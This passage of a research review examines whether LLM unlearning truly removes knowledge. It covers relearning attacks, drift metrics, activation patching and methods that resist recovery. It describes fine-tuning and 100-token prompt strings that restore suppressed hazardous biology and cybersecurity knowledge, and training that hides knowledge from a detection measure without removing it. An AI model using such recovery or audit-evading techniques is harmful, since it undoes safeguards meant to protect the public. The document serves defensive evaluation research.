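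Xu and colleagues limit their claim to a fixed protocol, with a set amount of relearning data from a set source. They need this limit because the Yi-6B model at a distance of 31.7 either recovered or stayed near 0%, depending on the relearning data. No measurement taken before relearning could predict both outcomes without accounting for that data.

The unlearning method makes a difference even with the same kind of data. A Yi-6B model unlearned with WAGLE had a distance of 26.0, and relearning on unrelated text raised its forget accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.5%. The GA model had a distance of 31.7 but regained most of its accuracy after relearning on unrelated text. Both models relearned on as much text as they had been made to forget, though the GA model had unlearned twice as many requests.

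### Why small changes might be easier to reverse

Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the difference between reversible and irreversible forgetting. They treat the model as a chain of layers with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$, and unlearning as a change $E_i$ to each matrix. If we leave out the nonlinear steps between layers, the change in the output of a two-layer model is

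$$(W_2+E_2)(W_1+E_1)x - W_2W_1x = E_2W_1x + W_2E_1x + E_2E_1x.$$

The first two terms each contain one layer's change. The last contains both, because the second layer acts on a signal that the first has already altered. Adding layers adds more of these combined terms. They are negligible when the changes are small, but can dominate when the changes are large and spread over many layers.

To see how quickly this happens, imagine 32 layers that each multiply a number by 1. If unlearning changes every multiplier to 1.01, the output rises by 37%, close to the 32% sum of the separate changes. If it changes every multiplier to 1.1, the output rises by about 2,000%, while the separate changes add up to only 320%.

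The second part of the argument is that a small change to the last layer can ruin accuracy while every earlier layer works exactly as before. The last layer gives each possible token a score, and the model predicts the token with the highest score. If the correct token scores 5.0 and the next-highest scores 4.9, lowering the correct token's score by 0.2 makes the prediction wrong. When accuracy is lost this way, relearning has to change little to restore it.

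This explains how a model could lose all its accuracy and still be easy to restore. Xu and colleagues go on to relate the size of the changes to their measurements. For example, if unlearning changes a layer's activations by $E_i'$, PCA similarity falls by at most an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\lVert E_i' \rVert}{\lambda_{1,i} - \lambda_{2,i}},$$

where $\lambda_{1,i}$ and $\lambda_{2,i}$ are the variances along the first two components. They give similar limits for PCA shift, CKA and Fisher information.

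All of these are upper bounds. They show that small changes cause little drift, so large drift requires large changes. Large changes can still cause little drift, because they can cancel out. The bounds also don't show that a model that has drifted far is hard to restore, because the mathematics doesn't cover relearning. For example, if one layer added a large constant to its activations and the next layer subtracted it, the mean PCA distance could be huge, but the model's output would be the same and it would have forgotten nothing.

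### Drift is not the same as missing information

The same example shows the main limitation of measuring drift. A model can drift far from the original and still retain the information in question. It might also lose a single fact with hardly any drift.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models to behave more like the original model on other text. This generally reduced the internal drift while leaving forgetting largely intact, so some of the drift was unnecessary for the forgetting. Their own method includes a similar repair step, constrained to preserve forgetting. That step raised accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 57.9% to 63.8%, while accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge stayed at about 29%, where guessing would give 25%.

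Mean PCA distance also covers only two directions per layer. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that unlearning in Llama-3.1-8B mostly changes the directions of greatest variance, and that relearning easily reverses these changes. More lasting changes in other directions would barely affect the distance.

### Comparing with a retrained model

A model that never trained on the forget set is a more informative reference. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) points out that comparing an unlearned model with the original shows how much it has changed, but not whether the change is consistent with forgetting. Comparing it with models retrained without the forget set does show this. Retraining is practical for the small image classifiers in the study. The researchers trained ten models without one class of images to get a range for how much retrained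 models normally differ from one another.

For images of the forgotten class, the average CKA between retrained models was about 0.80, while the original model's CKA with them was 0.58. An unlearning method called SCRUB reduced accuracy on the class to zero and kept 99% accuracy on the others, but its CKA with the retrained models was only 0.52. By this measure, unlearning had made the model less similar to the retrained models it was meant to match. All seven methods Yong and colleagues tested fell outside the normal range on the forgotten class.

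Falling outside the range does not prove that a model retains the information, because it may have forgotten the data in a different way. Yong and colleagues show that two models can give identical outputs while representing the data differently. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that models that scored well on unlearning tests were not necessarily closer in CKA to a retrained model than the original model was.

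### Transplanting activations

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, test whether a language model's activations still carry a particular answer. They use the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model that trained only on the retain set. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the original model a question and record the log-probability of the correct answer.
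2. Run it again, but replace its activations at one layer, at the positions where it predicts the answer, with the reference model's. The log-probability drops by $\Delta^{\text{ref}}$ if the original holds knowledge there that the reference lacks.
3. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations and record the drop, $\Delta^{\text{unl}}$.
4. Compare the two drops at every layer $l$ where $\Delta^{\text{ref}}$ exceeds 0.05.

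If the unlearned model has lost the information, its activations should do as much damage as the reference model's. If they still carry the answer, the rest of the original model can read it and the drop will be small. The score averages the ratio of the two drops, giving more weight to layers that hold more of the knowledge:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}} \cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ref}},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ref}}}$$

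A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference model. In one example, the reference model's activations at layer 13 lowered the log-probability of the answer, "historical fiction", by 1.30, while the unlearned model's activations lowered it by 0.30, a ratio of 0.23. The overall score was 0.21, so most of the knowledge was still readable.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on 30 models that had trained on the forget set and 30 that had not. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.65 for CKA and 0.71 for Fisher information. They computed CKA and Fisher information by comparing each model with the reference model, whereas Xu and colleagues compare it with the original, and they did not test mean PCA distance. Still, the results suggest that neither CKA nor Fisher information is a reliable sign of whether knowledge is present.

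Needing a reference model may not be much of an obstacle. When Lee and colleagues left it out and used only the drops from the unlearned models, the ranking of 150 models hardly changed.

However, the score counts any damage at least as great as the reference model's as complete erasure, so a model that has collapsed altogether, like Yi-6B after 100 GA requests, would probably score near 1 even if relearning could restore it. The main trials also covered only short factual answers from TOFU.

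### Can an internal test forecast relearning?

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a forecast of this kind on a much larger scale. Their measure translates activations from the middle and later layers into words and records how often the forgotten author's name is among the top ten candidates when the model's answer omits it. They scale the result so that 0 matches a model trained only on the retain set and 1 matches the original model. The median across 398 unlearned models was 0.69.

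They then fine-tuned a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the rest. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer steps (rank correlation −0.70). Scores correlated more weakly, at 0.35, with how much a model recovered beyond what the retain-only model gained from the same fine-tuning. That correlation fell to 0.18 among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, which are the ones an auditor would most want to check. The measure also barely predicted which individual facts would return.

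When Song and colleagues trained models to lower their scores on the measure, the average score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten answers that returned after fine-tuning rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the knowledge harder for the test to detect without removing it. This is a reason to be cautious about Xu and colleagues' suggestion that developers use drift to choose learning rates and numbers of requests.

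In the same study, the transplant score, which tests for specific knowledge, tracked recovery during relearning more closely. Models unlearned with GA+GD recovered 2.5% of the forgotten answers when their transplant score was 0.97, and 80% when it was 0.34. Models unlearned with RMU recovered 0% at a score of 0.99 and 70% at 0.17. These results cover only a few configurations.

### Restoring individual features

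Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, try to bring forgotten information back without changing any weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a layer's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In an image classifier, they pick out the features most specific to the forgotten class, such as birds. They then push those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original:

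$$\hat h_j = h_j^{\text{unl}} + \alpha\,(h_j^{\text{orig}} - h_j^{\text{unl}})$$

If the model recognises birds again, Jang and colleagues conclude that unlearning had only suppressed the information. Accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100% with several methods, but stayed at 0% with EU-K, which resets some of the layers.

But a model retrained without the bird images also rose from 0% to as much as 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to what the retrained model had kept from general pre-training on a large image collection. The test may also have supplied some of the information, because it takes feature values from the original model and, with $\alpha$ set to 10, moves each feature ten times as far as needed to match them. A high restoration rate therefore cannot show that the unlearned model had kept anything from the bird images it was supposed to forget.

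## Does recovery prove that the information was still there?

Recovery alone does not prove that the information was still there, because relearning is itself training. Xu and colleagues usually fine-tuned the unlearned model on the forget set and then measured its accuracy on the same text. A high score could mean that the information had survived unlearning or that the model had learned it again.

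### Two missing controls

Two further experiments would help to separate these explanations, and the study reports neither. One is to put a model that never saw the forget set through the same relearning. Let $R(\theta)$ be model $\theta$ after relearning, and let $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ be a model trained without the forget set. The difference

$$E(R(\theta_u)) - E(R(\theta_{\text{ref}}))$$

is the part of the final score that new learning cannot explain. If the unlearned model ended at 78% and the reference model at 77%, almost all of the recovery could be new learning. Even then, the information might still be there, because unlearning can leave a model too damaged to learn as well as the reference does.

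The other control is to give the original model the same fine-tuning. This would show how much accuracy rises from further training on the forget set when there is nothing to restore. It would have taken no more compute than the relearning runs, whereas building a reference model for Yi-6B would require repeating its pre-training.

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) made small image generators forget a class of images, then compared how fast they regained it with how fast a reference model, retrained on only the retain set, learned it. The unlearned model was slower on MNIST (handwritten digits), which suggests that unlearning had worked, but faster on CelebA (celebrity photographs), which suggests that it still held some of the forgotten data. Without the reference model, both cases would have looked like recovery.

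### Scores above the original

Relearning sometimes raised forget accuracy above its original level. After 100 requests at learning rates of 3×10⁻⁶ and 5×10⁻⁶, all six of the original methods ended above 78.9%, and NPO+KL reached 83.8% at both rates. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning acts as "contrastive regularization", in which pushing the model away from a text and then training it on that text again strengthens the relevant features and leads to more general patterns.

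A simpler explanation is that relearning trained the models on the same data used to test them. Retain accuracy never rose more than 0.1 points above its original 65.5%, although more general patterns should have helped there too. The highest scores also came from models that unlearning had barely affected, whereas one would expect the opposite if unlearning were causing the gain. NPO+KL had lowered forget accuracy by about one point before relearning raised it to 83.8%. GA had lowered it by more than 60 points, and those models ended at 80% to 81%.

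After a single unlearning request, relearning on the forget set never raised accuracy above 78.9%. This fits the simpler explanation less well, because it shows that a brief pass over the text does not always add much. Fine-tuning the original model on the same text would show how much of the gain comes from the training itself.

### How much of the score could be memory?

The best reply to the objection is that relearning also works without the forget set. In the GA model whose forget accuracy had fallen to zero, training on unrelated text restored that accuracy to 65.7%, and training on retain text restored it to 75.9%. Neither text contains the forgotten documents, so the model cannot have learned them from it, and something about them must have survived unlearning.

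But what survived may have been general language ability. The collapsed model could not predict even common words. Regaining grammar, stock phrases and programming syntax would raise its accuracy on any code or abstract, including text it had never seen.

Yao and colleagues, who also measured accuracy token by token, provide a way to estimate how much. They tested the original Yi-6B on newer text, without retraining it, and called this "approximate retraining". The model scored 69.0% on newer papers, the same as on the forget set, and 72.9% on newer code, compared with 80.7% on the forget set. The membership test shows the same contrast, with an AUC of 51% for papers, about chance, and 82% for code.

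Xu and colleagues do not say how much of their forget set is code. If the set had the same properties as Yao and colleagues' data, an accuracy of 78.9% would mean that about 85% of it was code, and a model that had never seen it would score about 72%. Memorisation would then explain about 7 of the 78.9 percentage points.

This estimate is rough. Xu and colleagues report a perplexity of 3.8 on the forget set, higher than Yao and colleagues found for either papers (3.65) or code (2.40), so the texts or the scoring must differ. The newer text may also be harder or easier than the forget set for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Still, memorisation would account for at most about 8 points under any mixture of papers and code.

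The 65.7% accuracy after relearning on unrelated text is therefore below the 69% to 73% that a model with no exposure to the forget set would probably score. It shows that the model regained a general ability to predict code and prose, but not that it regained particular documents. The 75.9% after relearning on retain text is a few points above that range, and the difference could come from surviving memories or from practice on similar text.

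Relearning can revive abilities that it does not teach. Another GA model recovered in school maths this way, but school maths was not what it was supposed to forget.

How much general repair relearning can do depends on how widely unlearning has changed the model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, present a framework for measuring this. TRIAGE compares three kinds of text: the forget set, adjacent text from the same field that the model should still know, and general text from Wikipedia. For each kind of text $C$, it calculates the relative change in Fisher information:

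$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C;\theta_0) - F(C;\theta_u)\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta_0)\rVert}$$

TRIAGE classes an update as having no effect if every change is below 1.5%. Otherwise, it classes the update as globally destructive if the change on general text exceeds 1% and is at least three-quarters as large as the larger of the changes on the forget set and the adjacent text. It classes the remaining updates as partially localised if the forget set changed more than the adjacent text, and as mainly collateral damage if it did not.

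Ataee and Triantafillou tested 12 methods on WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge. With Llama-3.1-8B, only RMU was partially localised, and the margin was small, with a change of 7.1% on the forget set and 6.0% on adjacent text. Perplexity rose roughly ten-thousandfold on the forget set and a hundredfold on adjacent text. When relearning on related material improves such a model, some of the improvement may come from repairing damage to its knowledge of the surrounding field.

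### Learning the test instead of the facts

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's answers about facts that were never in its training data. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* with Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU benchmark existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. The gain could not be recovered knowledge, because the model had never learned about these authors. Feng and colleagues attribute it to spurious patterns in the benchmark.

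The format of the relearning data matters too. Feng and colleagues took one model that had unlearned hazardous biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from full-length texts. They then retrained both models on retain data in each format. Relearning generally needed fewer examples when the format matched that of the unlearning data. A tester who uses a different format could therefore conclude too readily that the information is gone.

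Even a prompt can carry information into a model. Some attacks search for a string of tokens that, when placed before a question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. In one case, a 100-token string raised accuracy on about 1,300 four-option biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculate that storing that many correct answers takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits.

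The answers would fit in the string, but that doesn't prove they were in it. The search used fewer than ten questions, but it also used the original model's internal activity, which could have supplied information about other questions. Feng and colleagues tested this possibility directly by training a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the test questions and using it to find a string. That string raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

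Some recoveries are too large to explain this way. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples cannot contain the answers to more than a thousand questions. They might teach the model how to answer in the right format, but most of the knowledge was probably still in the model.

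### Why sentence form matters

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, provide clearer evidence that specific facts can survive. They started with a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that had trained on all 200 TOFU authors and made it forget ten of them. The test was whether the model could still give those authors' full names, for example when asked who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They compared two kinds of relearning data:

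- **Same topic:** other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where a named author was born.
- **Same form:** questions asking for the full names of different authors.

They measured how similar the wording was by counting the single-character edits $d$ needed to turn one string into another:

$$\text{similarity}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the same-form data and 0.23 for the same-topic data.

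The same-form data consistently produced more recovery, even though only the same-topic data contained the forgotten names. After 50 steps of GA, the same-form data restored some names after only a few relearning steps, while the same-topic data restored none even after many. If a model gives an unusual full name exactly after fine-tuning on other people's names, it almost certainly retained that name through unlearning.

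Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that how well relearning works depends on how closely the relearning text is related to the forgotten topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that BLUR's relearning sets differed in size, so models trained on the larger sets received more updates. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best result during training, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, even "lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

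Similarity of form might also help explain why retain text restored Xu and colleagues' collapsed model better than unrelated text did. Yoon and colleagues propose paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning. In their experiments, this made forgetting faster and reduced later recovery.

### Testing on other forgotten facts

A cleaner way to test for surviving information is to relearn some of the forgotten facts and test the model on others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses a design of this kind from Deeb and Roger (2024):

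1. Divide the facts into two groups, 80% and 20%, so that knowing one group helps as little as possible with the other.
2. Make the model unlearn both groups.
3. Fine-tune it on the 80%.
4. Test it on the 20%.

If accuracy on the second group rises, the fine-tuning data cannot have supplied those facts directly. The table shows accuracy (%) for Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning and after relearning.

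| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of historical events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

RMU models regained 62% to 90% of the accuracy they had lost. MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain blocks towards being perpendicular to their original direction, was little better at preventing this recovery.

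The two additions, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR) and minor component unlearning (MCU), are designed to resist relearning. Both steer unlearning away from the directions in which activations vary most, because relearning easily reverses changes there. CIR removes those directions from each weight update. MCU removes them, along with the average activation, before calculating the unlearning loss.

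A simplified mathematical model explains why this should help. After $T$ relearning steps, the share of the change that relearning has reversed in direction $k$ is approximately

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, it has reversed only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

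With both additions, MLP Breaking models regained only 9% to 18% of their lost accuracy. They also scored 63.8% to 64.7% on a general knowledge test, close to the original model's 65.1%. MCU did little without CIR. On the cybersecurity questions, it lowered RMU's accuracy after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%. The main experiments tested relearning but not jailbreaks or quantization.

The held-out design does not rule out every form of new learning. Feng and colleagues' experiment showed that practice on some questions can help with others even when the model knows none of the facts. But the most resistant models were trained on the same relearning data, and their accuracy rose by only 4 to 6 points. Unless unlearning had made those models worse at learning, practice can explain only a small part of the 23- to 31-point gains with RMU.

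A reference model, like the one Song and colleagues used with held-out TOFU authors, would test this more directly.

### Is "unlearning" the right word?

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use "machine unlearning" only for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely defined forget set. The match can be approximate. If $\mathcal{L}$ denotes the distribution of models that a random training procedure can produce, the requirement is

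$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_u),\, \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big) \le \tau$$

for a chosen measure of distance and tolerance $\tau$. By this standard, reducing Yi-6B's forget accuracy to zero is a failure, because a retrained model would probably score around 70%. Xu and colleagues define the goal of unlearning in much the same way, but their tests of reversibility compare models with the original instead of a retrained one.

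The position paper classes GA and NPO as "output likelihood suppression" and RMU and PDU as "internal representation obfuscation". It accepts that these methods can be useful, but says that in general they do not produce the same result as retraining. It also recommends recovery tests that compare the unlearned model with a retrained reference model.

The argument extends to abilities that a model gains from its training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to make the model unlearn it. The model may refuse to repeat that reasoning but still be better at maths from having trained on it. Under the strict definition, it should lose that advantage as well.

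Yoon and colleagues consider several objections. One is that users may only need the model not to reveal certain information. The authors agree that this can be enough, but regard it as a different goal. Another objection is that retraining a large model costs too much. They reply that researchers can use the best available substitute and state what it is. A third is that a retrained model might still give the "forgotten" answer because the same fact appears elsewhere in its training data. They think a correctly unlearned model should then be able to give that answer too.

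They are open to keeping "unlearning" as a broad term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning", provided that each label commits researchers to a specific guarantee and the evidence needed to support it.
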